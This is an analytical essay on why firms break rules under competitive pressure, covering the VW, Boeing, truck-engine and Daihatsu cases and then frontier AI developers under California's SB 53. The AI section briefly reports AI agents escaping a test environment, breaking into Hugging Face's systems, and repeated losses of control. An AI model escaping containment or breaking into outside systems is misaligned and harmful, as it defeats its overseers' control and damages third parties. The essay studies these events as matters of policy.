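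Textbooks often present Ford's sale of the Pinto as pure calculation because a company memo compared the cost of a safer tank ($11 per vehicle, or about $137 million) with the value of the deaths, injuries and burnt cars it would prevent ($49.5 million). Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, argue that nobody at Ford decided to sell an unsafe car, and that the car was a routine outcome of separate parts of the organization doing their work.

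The Challenger and Pinto cases show how a group can lose sight of a danger that its members would normally take seriously. Vaughan suggests that the same process may help people break rules, but the price-fixers are her better evidence for that, because neither Challenger nor the Pinto is a clear case of breaking the law. The federal fuel-tank standard did not take effect until 1976, and by Vaughan's account NASA's managers followed the rules.

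### Excuses or causes

Offenders may have invented their justifications after the crime. *Other People's Money* and Benson's study both relied on people who had already been convicted. *The Making of a Mismarker* compared a convicted banker's version of his crime with the Securities and Exchange Commission's complaint and found that he had distorted the facts. *Sad Tales* (1982) found that the stories defendants told probation officers did not affect their sentences, but the defendants may not have known that, and they also had their self-respect to protect.

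Researchers can reduce this problem by asking about justifications before anyone has broken a rule. Mikko Siponen and Anthony Vance did so in a 2010 vignette study of computer security. Employees who agreed with the usual justifications were more willing to break security rules, and their agreement predicted their willingness better than the sanctions they expected did. But agreement and willingness were measured in the same questionnaire, and someone who already intends to share a password will readily agree that sharing it does no harm.

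Vaughan also objects that vignettes usually tell respondents the act is a violation, which managers at work may not know. Vignettes can therefore test whether people will excuse a breach they recognise, but not whether they would have recognised it without being told.

Laboratory evidence that moral reminders make people more honest is weaker than it once seemed. A 2008 experiment by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely found that students who had just tried to recall the Ten Commandments did not cheat on a test. When 25 laboratories repeated the procedure, the reminder did not reduce cheating. A 2012 paper reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top instead of the bottom. The same researchers failed to replicate the result in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found signs that someone had fabricated data in one of its experiments.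 These studies tested moral reminders, so their failures do not refute Sykes and Matza, but they do remove some of the best-known experimental support for the idea that honesty depends on whether people have a moral rule in mind.

Records made at the time, like those Vaughan used and those investigators later obtained from Volkswagen and Boeing, are better evidence of what people believed when they acted. Vaughan also cites Peter Grabosky's review of 17 cases of misconduct in public organizations, which found signs in only two that anyone had carefully weighed costs and benefits. Such calculation seems uncommon in the cases researchers have examined closely, though people who calculate carefully would also leave less in writing. No one knows how often a justification leads people to do something they would otherwise have refused to do.

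### When nobody sees a breach

Normalization can stop both fear of penalties and conscience from preventing violations. A manager who sincerely believes that her plant is complying doesn't expect an inspector to find a violation, so a larger fine doesn't change what she does. She will also say truthfully in a survey that she believes in obeying the law. Excess compliance that rests on norms can therefore disappear from a firm without anyone there becoming less honest or deciding to cheat.

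People with a loyalty outside the firm may be harder to persuade to break rules. Vaughan cites a 1963 study by Richard Quinney, in which pharmacists who saw themselves mainly as professionals were less likely to break the rules than those who saw themselves mainly as business people. But Thiokol's engineers were also professionals, and their objection to launching Challenger failed partly because of their profession's standards.

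An outside inspector can compare a plant with its permit instead of with what the plant's staff accepted last year, but only by using measurements that the staff have not already interpreted. NASA had internal and external safety panels, but they learned about the boosters mainly from the engineers who had classified the damage as acceptable. The Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call on the night before the Challenger launch.

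## Case reports: respected firms that broke the rules under competitive pressure

A regulator can rely less on a firm's judgement by making every product pass a standard test. But a manufacturer that knows exactly what the test involves can build a product that performs well during the test and differently afterwards. While trying to keep up with competitors, several respected manufacturers have done this or misled the officials who decided what to check.

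### Truck engines that knew the test

The US Clean Air Act limits how much nitrogen oxide (NOx) new engines may emit, and forbids devices that defeat an engine's emission controls. NOx contributes to smog and soot, which can cause asthma attacks and premature death. In the 1990s the EPA checked heavy diesel engines with a 20-minute test that imitated stop-and-go city driving. According to the Justice Department's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement With Diesel Engine Industry* (1998), seven manufacturers, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, sold about 1.3 million engines with software that kept emissions within the limits during this test but disabled the controls in normal highway driving. On the highway the engines emitted up to three times the permitted NOx. The seven manufacturers had 95 percent of the American market.

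The software's highway setting saved fuel but increased NOx emissions, according to DieselNet. Truckers watch their fuel bills closely, while their exhaust mostly harms strangers. A manufacturer that left its emission controls on would probably have had to sell an engine that used more fuel than those of its six competitors. If all seven had left them on, none would have lost sales to the others, but no firm could count on the rest to do so.

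The settlement did not establish who had known what. The companies denied polluting illegally, and Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test* reports their claim that the agency had known about the designs. The government alleged in the Federal Register (1998) that Mack and Renault had not adequately disclosed their software. Whoever is right, the certification test failed as a restraint because it left out the conditions of long-distance driving. Because nearly the whole industry used similar software, engineers could also use the neutralization "everyone does it."

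The practice came to light in 1997, when the EPA tested one company's engine and then began a wider investigation. The seven firms agreed to pay $83.4 million in civil penalties, then the largest sum in environmental enforcement history. They also had to spend an estimated $850 million or more on cleaner engines, recalls and testing, and $109.5 million on other projects to reduce NOx.

The civil penalties came to about $64 for each of the 1.3 million engines. The whole settlement cost about $800 per engine, and part of that paid for improvements the firms would soon have needed anyway. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that they had to meet the 2004 emission standards 15 months early. General Motors had received similarly light treatment in 1995, when it settled a case over defeat devices in 500,000 Cadillacs for $45 million, or $90 a car.

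### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In 1998 the United States also adopted much stricter NOx standards for cars, which manufacturers had to meet in full by model year 2007. A manufacturer could not sell a model without an EPA certificate, and its application had to describe any device that altered how the emission controls worked.

In the Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, Volkswagen (VW) admitted that supervisors in engine development had realised they could not design a diesel car that met new American emissions standards and also attracted enough buyers. From 2006 their staff created software that recognised the official test and cut back the emission controls on the road, where the cars emitted up to 35 times as much NOx as the standards allowed. Audi, a VW subsidiary, did something similar with larger engines that cleaned their exhaust with a urea solution. Using enough of the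 solution on the road would have required more frequent servicing and a bigger tank, which would have reduced luggage space.

Many people at VW knew about the cheating software. VW's engineers had borrowed the idea from Audi, and in May 2006 one of them warned colleagues by email that Audi's function was "pure" cheating and could not be used in the American project. That autumn, lower-level engineers objected to the software with their supervisors' support and took the matter to the head of engine development. At a meeting in November, he decided to go ahead with it and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

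Davis hoped that engineers would restrain firms by objecting together on principle, but here such objections failed. The plea agreement describes no one taking them to a regulator for almost nine years. The usual account of normalization also doesn't fit the start of the scheme very well, because the man who told others not to get caught must have known he was breaking a rule.

In 2012 some Volkswagen cars on the road began to suffer hardware failures. Engineers suspected that the defeat device, the software that detected emissions tests, was keeping the cars in test mode, which they were not designed to run in for long. The engineers explained this to two senior supervisors, who told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it. They then made the software better at recognising a test by having it check whether anyone was turning the steering wheel. By this time they were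 treating the defeat device as a component with a fault to fix. Some employees again raised concerns, but did so by asking a superior for approval, which he gave. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars during maintenance and told customers that it was an improvement.

Outside researchers, rather than VW's engineers, exposed the cheating. A team at West Virginia University, working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured emissions from diesel cars on the road. In 2014 VW employees learned that two of the three cars tested had emitted up to about 40 times the NOx limit that applied in the laboratory. The team's leader, David Carder, had earlier helped pioneer portable emissions testing as part of the truck engine settlement, according to Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers’ 1998 Battle With EPA*. The 1998 case had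 not deterred VW, but it had helped produce the equipment used to detect the excess emissions.

California's air regulator questioned VW for more than a year and received false explanations. The regulator made progress after American regulators threatened not to certify the 2016 models. For a meeting in August 2015, VW supervisors approved a script that continued the deception, but an employee ignored it and told the regulator that some cars treated their emissions differently in the laboratory and on the road.

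VW paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion. It had already agreed to provide about $11 billion for car owners and a fund to offset the pollution. Together, these sums come to about $26,000 for each of the roughly 585,000 vehicles.

On the penalty model, a bill that large should have deterred VW. If the company had expected to earn $2,000 on each car, an invented figure, cheating would have been profitable only if the chance of exposure was below about 8 percent. But managers in 2006 had earlier settlements as a guide, and at the truck makers' $800 per engine, cheating would have been profitable even if exposure had been certain. It is unclear whether anyone at VW made such a calculation before the company decided to cheat. In April 2014, after the road tests, a VW task force presented the possible fines to a supervisor, and the company continued to conceal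 the software.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with the A320neo, a fuel-efficient Airbus airliner. It wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the new plane without simulator training, which would save airlines money. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify new airliners, and at the time one of its units, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided what extra training pilots needed. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* quotes a report by Democratic staff in Congress, which concluded that "schedule pressure was visible to all Boeing employees working on the 737 MAX program."

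The MAX's larger engines made it unstable in some situations, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without the pilot's command. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Aircraft Evaluation Group about the range of speeds at which MCAS could operate. The group therefore set the training requirements on the basis of incomplete information. (In 2022 a jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud.)

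Investigators disagreed about how far responsibility extended beyond the two pilots. In *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed engineers' faulty assumptions, managers' lack of openness, and an FAA too close to the company to oversee it. The report also describes a chief project engineer who approved MCAS without fully understanding it, which suggests that important knowledge never reached some of the people in charge. The committee's Republicans called the report partisan.

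The FAA was the main restraint that failed, partly because it depended on Boeing for information, as NASA's reviewers had depended on the engineers they were reviewing. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee's staff replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulations were faulty.

The crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed all 346 people on board and exposed the deception. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to defer the prosecution for three years. Boeing paid a $243.6 million penalty and agreed to provide $500 million for the victims' families and $1.77 billion for its airline customers.

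Boeing had no central compliance office when its pilots misled the FAA. It created one in 2020 and promised in its 2021 agreement with the Justice Department to run an effective compliance programme. In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) failed on a 737 MAX, according to a lawyer for the victims' families in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). The department declared Boeing in breach that May.

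The Justice Department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) with Boeing illustrates how a compliance office can exist and still miss the main risk. According to the agreement, Boeing's own safety assessments warned between 2021 and 2023 that doing assembly steps out of order could lead it to deliver defective aircraft. The compliance office took no part in those assessments, and senior executives gave priority to moving aircraft through the factory. Boeing agreed only that the prosecutors held these views, but they describe the same pressure to keep production moving that investigators found had existed before the crashes.

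Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025 the Justice Department instead promised not to prosecute. In return, Boeing agreed to pay a second $243.6 million penalty and $444.5 million to the crash victims' families, and to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety. The two penalties together equalled the maximum fine allowed by law. The Daily Record's *US appeals court upholds decision to dismiss Boeing criminal case* (2026) reports that Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed he had no authority to refuse, although in his view the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public".

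The Fifth Circuit appeals court rejected the families' challenge on March 31, 2026, in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). It held that the department had not violated their rights and that the court could not review whether dropping the case served the public interest. The families then asked the full court to reconsider, according to Chiem's *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* (2026). AVweb's *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin* describes the criminal case as over and payments from the new fund as imminent. Civil suits have continued. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports that an Illinois jury recently awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died in the Ethiopian crash.

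Under Boeing's two agreements with the department, the airlines were to receive nearly twice as much as the families of the dead. The families could also sue, so the agreements don't cover everything Boeing paid them. But the difference fits the evidence from share prices that a firm's customers are better able than other people to make it pay.

### Daihatsu's safety tests

In December 2023 an independent committee reported that Daihatsu, Toyota's small-car subsidiary, had cheated on regulatory safety tests for dozens of models, including some it built for other brands. In some side-impact tests, staff had set off the airbags with a timer instead of the car's own sensors.

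The committee mainly blamed very tight and rigid development schedules. Daihatsu prided itself on developing cars quickly, and a failed test would have delayed a launch, so testers felt they had to pass the first time. Managers seldom looked closely at how they did it. The committee held those managers responsible for the pressure rather than for ordering the cheating. At VW, by contrast, a department head made the decision in a meeting. A whistleblower had exposed an earlier set of falsified tests at Daihatsu that year. After the committee reported, Daihatsu temporarily stopped shipping all its models.

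### Whether these firms are typical

Like the Challenger study, these cases can't show how often competition leads firms to break rules. The truck engine case comes closest, because the government's allegations covered firms that together held 95 percent of the market. Even in that case, we don't know how many other rules the same firms obeyed under the same pressure.

Studies of whole markets avoid this problem. New York State requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested at private garages. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed about 28 million of these tests and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. These garages were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Drivers who want a pass can go elsewhere, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in the choice. Price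 restrictions may have made matters worse, because garages that can't compete on price have more reason to compete on leniency.

Cai and Liu (2009), in *Competition and Corporate Tax Avoidance*, found a similar pattern among Chinese industrial firms. They estimated each firm's true profits from its output and costs, then compared them with the profits it reported. Firms in more competitive industries hid more profit, and so did firms at a disadvantage to their competitors. The explanation for the garages does not apply here, because no customer was asking these firms to cheat. A more likely explanation is that a firm with thin margins needs the money more, particularly if its competitors are already underpaying their taxes.

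Neither study could assign competitors to firms at random. A garage with many competitors is usually in a busier area, and its customers' cars may differ in ways the researchers did not measure. Experiments can remove this doubt, but their results depend heavily on their design. For *Competition and Moral Behavior* (2023), Huber and colleagues invited research teams to design experiments on whether competition makes people behave less morally, and ran 45 of the designs on thousands of online participants. On average, competition made behavior slightly less moral, and the effect varied between designs by more than chance would explain.

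The small average effect is a reason not to generalize from the scandals, since it suggests that competition does not turn most people into cheats. It is weaker evidence about companies, because participants in an online experiment compete for small sums over a few minutes, with no department to run or launch date to meet. A firm can also respond to competition by promoting the managers who deliver on time, which a short experiment would not pick up.

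Competition can also reward firms for behaving well, if customers can see how they behave and care about it. That is why the pulp mill that made nappies cut its chlorinated discharges. In the scandals, at least one of these conditions was missing. Truck buyers could measure how much fuel an engine used, but had little reason to care how much NOx it emitted on the highway. Some of VW's customers presumably did care, since the company advertised its cars as "clean diesel", but they could not check. Airlines care a great deal about crashes, but they could not see how MCAS worked, and they also wanted cheap training.

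The manufacturers competed on what buyers could see, such as fuel economy, luggage space and delivery dates, and economised on what they couldn't. Because customers couldn't see the violations, the firms avoided most of the reputational penalty until someone else discovered them. Regulators could have made up for customers' ignorance, but they relied on a published test or on what the manufacturer told them. The people harmed were mostly outsiders, such as those who breathed the exhaust, or people who would learn of the danger only in an accident. Passengers on the 737 MAX had chosen an airline and a destination, and few would have known what flight software the plane used.

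The three firms were under time pressure for different reasons. Boeing was trying to catch up with a competitor's aircraft, and Daihatsu was trying to keep to its own fast schedule. VW's deadline came from the emission standards, although it could have met them by selling a less attractive car or no diesel at all. In all three cases, an honest answer from an engineer or technical pilot, or an honest report of a failed crash test, would have delayed a product or made it harder to sell. When the delay is certain and the harm is only possible, the person who raises the problem will find it harder to persuade colleagues, even if none of them wants to hurt anyone.

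Pulp mills also compete fiercely and harm strangers, but they mostly kept well within their permits. This is probably because a mill's neighbours can smell it and officials can sample its discharges at the pipe, whereas the manufacturers' violations were discovered only when someone tested a product in a way its makers had not planned for, or when an employee talked. Neither happened in time to prevent the 737 MAX crashes.

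## What AI developers have done when penalties were small

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete under conditions much like those the engine makers faced. A buyer can quickly find out what a new model can do, but can't see how carefully its developer tested it for dangerous behaviour or protected it from theft. Regulators get most of their information from the developers. California's law for this industry lets each company write many of its own safety rules. The fines for breaking those rules are small, so they are unlikely to explain any restraint developers have shown.

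### What the laws threaten

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers catastrophic risks, in which a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it manages these risks. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the idea as trusting companies, which have much of the expertise, to design their own precautions while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since drawn up similar regulatory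 frameworks.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Even the smallest company in this group takes in $1 million of revenue in less than 18 hours. Under the penalty model, such a company would ignore its framework whenever avoiding a violation cost more than $1 million, even if it were certain to be caught.

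The maximum penalty was originally $10 million. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists the cut among several changes to the bill, including one that narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the bill.

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico. Under the law's narrower categories, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it leads to death or injury, according to the National Law Review. If nobody is hurt and no other category applies, the expected penalty for failing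 to report the loss of control is zero, however likely detection is.

The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines for larger developers, up to 3 percent of annual turnover. A company with $10 billion in revenue could owe $300 million. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* reports that a bill proposed by New York lawmakers would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, so a repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million. Daily fines suit a race better than a fixed maximum does, because a developer that skips a precaution usually gains time.

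### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, which in California law means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. It blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

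No court had ruled on these allegations when the state filed the suit. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that California appeared to be singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that the company has published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

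California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The complaint says OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI organisations named in the suit, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million users, one defendant would owe $2.5 billion. A manager estimating the expected penalty beforehand could therefore have reached widely different figures.

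California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and wants the court to order changes in how the company works. An order that stopped a developer from testing its newest models for two months could easily cost it more than the fines, because competitors would keep testing theirs.

OpenAI has legal obligations beyond SB 53. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over the company's structure, describes 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained when they allowed OpenAI to restructure. One requires OpenAI's directors to consider only its mission, which is to make sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, when they make decisions about safety and security. An economist who counted only SB 53's $1 million penalty would underestimate the legal sanctions OpenAI faced, and might credit conscience for behavior that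 came from caution about lawsuits.

### Scores for promises to the White House

Developers had made safety promises before SB 53, with no penalty for breaking them. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models for dangerous behaviour. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 percent of the scores, and the whole team then settled the rest.

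The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Meta scored 67, and Apple came last with 13. xAI was not a signatory.

Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, with an average of 17 percent. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta, scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, which can't be right. Only five companies scored above zero and none scored more than two-thirds, so the average could not exceed 21 percent.) Companies scored next lowest on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, with an average of 34 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

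By contrast, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Like the car and aircraft makers, the AI companies readily did what helped to sell the product, and left much less evidence of precautions that mostly benefited strangers.

That evidence, however, comes only from what companies publish, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. A developer with excellent security may not disclose it, to avoid helping thieves. Some of the companies that scored zero for protecting weights mainly used other firms' models and had few weights to protect. The highest average score, 92 percent for labelling AI-generated sound and images, overstates how much labelling companies did, because many earned those points by not making models that generate sound or images.

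The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. Members may have wanted the approval of their peers, or learned from the Forum's technical reports. But they were also leading developers with more models to document. The first companies to sign also scored higher than later ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better, which would mean these companies had mostly promised to continue what they were doing.

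OpenAI's first place is another reason for caution. Companies earn points for describing their precautions, and California now alleges that OpenAI's descriptions misled the public. The suit mostly concerns events after the scoring ended, so it doesn't strictly contradict the ranking, but a company can publish a lot about safety and still lose control of its agents.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

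SB 53 turned some promises into legal duties by allowing large developers to be fined for breaking their own frameworks. The first public dispute over this duty came within weeks. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. In the accompanying safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it was treating the model as "High" in cybersecurity, meaning that the model might remove obstacles to large-scale hacking. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but chose the higher category as a precaution.

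The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that this category also triggered a requirement in OpenAI's framework for safeguards against a highly capable model acting deceptively or sabotaging research. The group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53", Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

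OpenAI's defence rests on its reading of the framework. In the system card, the company said it had recently realised that the wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every model rated High in cybersecurity needed these safeguards during internal use. It had meant to require them only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, an ability it calls long-range autonomy. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no robust test and relied on substitutes.

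The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not think they were ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

If OpenAI did break the law, the small fine may not have been the reason. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, pointed out that SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed. OpenAI could easily have reworded its framework before the release, and a company that was calculating carefully would have done so. An oversight, or a reading of the rules that suited the release date, seems more likely. OpenAI also published the ambiguous wording, which made it easier for critics to find, whereas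 Volkswagen hid its emissions cheating.

The case shows a weakness in fining companies for breaking rules they write themselves. Under SB 53, the easiest way for a developer to avoid a fine is to promise less. In this case, the company wrote the rule, later explained what it had meant, and ran the tests that determined whether the rule applied. ASARCO also argued that a rule did not cover its smelter, but the Environmental Protection Agency had written that rule and could investigate the smelter's emissions itself.

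### Pauses, a delay and a dropped pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic promised less by removing its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, though it could still choose to pause. SB 53 gave every large developer a reason to weaken its written commitments, but competition would have given them one even without the law, and we can't tell from the timing which mattered to Anthropic.

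OpenAI's restraint came mostly after the July break-in. On August 4 the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and officials from other states wrote to the company, complaining that it had failed to confirm that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated. That month OpenAI said that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached a critical threshold at which it might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security, according to Fortune (2026), and said the improvements required "substantial engineering work". Later in the year it also shelved a planned release.

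These measures were probably expensive, and nobody had yet fined OpenAI, but they are weak evidence of conscience. The company had just suffered an embarrassing failure, several states were asking questions, and a second break-in would have strengthened any lawsuit. SB 53 binds large developers to their frameworks, so OpenAI may also have had a legal duty to stop some of the work if its framework required better safeguards at that threshold. Managers who were simply alarmed by what their agents had done would have acted the same way. The pauses show that OpenAI would give up some speed after a serious incident, which is more than the penalty model predicts from a $1 million fine, but they don't show why it did so.

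The disclosures raise the same difficulty. The Next Web notes that OpenAI itself disclosed its part in the break-in, and that Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes by their own models within days, although the July incident had not triggered California's law. But OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, so at least one outsider already knew. Once OpenAI's case was in the news, Anthropic and Meta also had more to lose by being found out later. They may have checked for their own lapses, as many American plant managers did after reading about another company's fine.

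OpenAI then asked California to toughen SB 53, which it had once opposed. It wanted developers to monitor their models for serious incidents and improve security during development. OpenAI may have changed its mind, but it may also have acted out of commercial interest. A company that has already paid for safeguards gains if its competitors must buy them too, much as a pulp mill could more easily spend money on wastewater treatment once a rule made its rivals do the same. OpenAI also proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident, limited to conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

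Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model is the best candidate for voluntary restraint. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main reasons he gave were securing the model's weights and improving its alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). He said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

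Companies had scored worst in Wang and colleagues' study on their promise to protect model weights, and customers can hardly see whether a developer keeps that promise. Six weeks is also a long delay in this industry, since Amodei wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, the delay would use up nearly half of its lead.

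But a delay that the chief executive announces in an essay can also bring commercial benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and Amodei calls this process a "Race to the Top". He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Both could be true, since a company can lose sales one month and gain engineers the next. His account gives Anthropic a calculated motive for restraint as well as a normative one. He presents this as an advantage, because competitors who don't share the company's values may still copy its precautions.

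The announcement also came less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading publicly. New shareholders might dislike a delay, which would make it more costly, or they might welcome it as a sign that the company was unlikely to have a disaster like OpenAI's. A theft of its weights would now visibly affect its share price. Outsiders can't tell which consideration mattered without knowing when Anthropic decided on the delay and what its managers said to each other. They also can't easily check that the model would otherwise have been ready to train six weeks earlier.

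Amodei also announced a precaution that is harder to use as publicity because it operates inside the company. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. The company describes the wait as experimental. Waiting will put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage when a competitor is close behind, and customers would probably not notice a lapse. Outside evaluators may be able to check, because Anthropic has promised them access similar to an employee's and has begun working with them. That promise is also voluntary, but Amodei wants Congress to make such evaluators part of the law.

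## Would reputation, staff and norms hold in an AI race?

When a developer delays training for six weeks, the main cost is probably the risk that a competitor gets ahead in the meantime. How much that risk matters depends on what the developer expects to gain by winning. The penalty model treats it as just another part of c, the cost of compliance, and leaves out every cost of breaking a rule except the expected penalty. In an extended version, a developer complies if

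c + d × W ≤ expected penalty + reputational, staff and normative costs

Here c covers only direct spending, W is the value of winning the race, and d is how much following the rule lowers the developer's chance of winning. The right-hand side is what the developer would lose by breaking the rule, including the money its managers would give up to avoid doing something they think is wrong.

A hypothetical developer would have to spend $0.2 billion on longer safety tests, and the delay would lower its chance of winning by one percentage point. Skipping the tests would cost it $3 billion in lost business, staff departures and guilt, and the expected penalty is close to zero. If winning is worth $100 billion, compliance costs $1.2 billion (0.2 + 0.01 × 100), so the developer complies. If winning is worth $1,000 billion, compliance costs $10.2 billion, so the developer skips the tests, even though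 its customers, staff and managers have not changed.

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. With them, restraint would no longer hold once the prize exceeded $280 billion. If the prize were $1,000 billion, the expected penalty would have to reach $7.2 billion to restore restraint. The European Union limits fines to 3 percent of turnover, so an expected penalty that large would require a company with a turnover of $240 billion that was certain to be fined.

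Even with the larger prize, the developer complies again if its rivals visibly keep the same rule and d falls to 0.1 percentage points. Compliance then costs $1.2 billion. Visibility matters because a developer that secretly broke the rule would still gain its full head start if rivals kept the rule no matter what. Breaking it gains the developer little only if rivals would soon notice and drop the rule too.

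Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identified several conditions that help competing developers cooperate on safety. Two of them concern d. A developer should lose little by keeping a rule that its rivals break, and gain little by breaking one that they keep. Cooperation is also easier if developers trust each other, and if they all gain a lot from shared caution and lose a lot from shared carelessness. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, acknowledge that W may be smaller than people assume. Companies that arrive later can copy the leader's research, and the race may have no definite end, so a developer that falls a month behind would not lose the whole prize.

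### Two models of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, calculated how careful teams would be if their only reason for caution was the risk of causing a disaster themselves. Each team has some ability to build AI and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster. If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each chooses

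safety = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams and μ is the range over which ability varies. The "enmity" e runs from 0, if a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, if it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. When μ is small, a team gains a lot of ground by skimping on safety, as a developer does when d is large.

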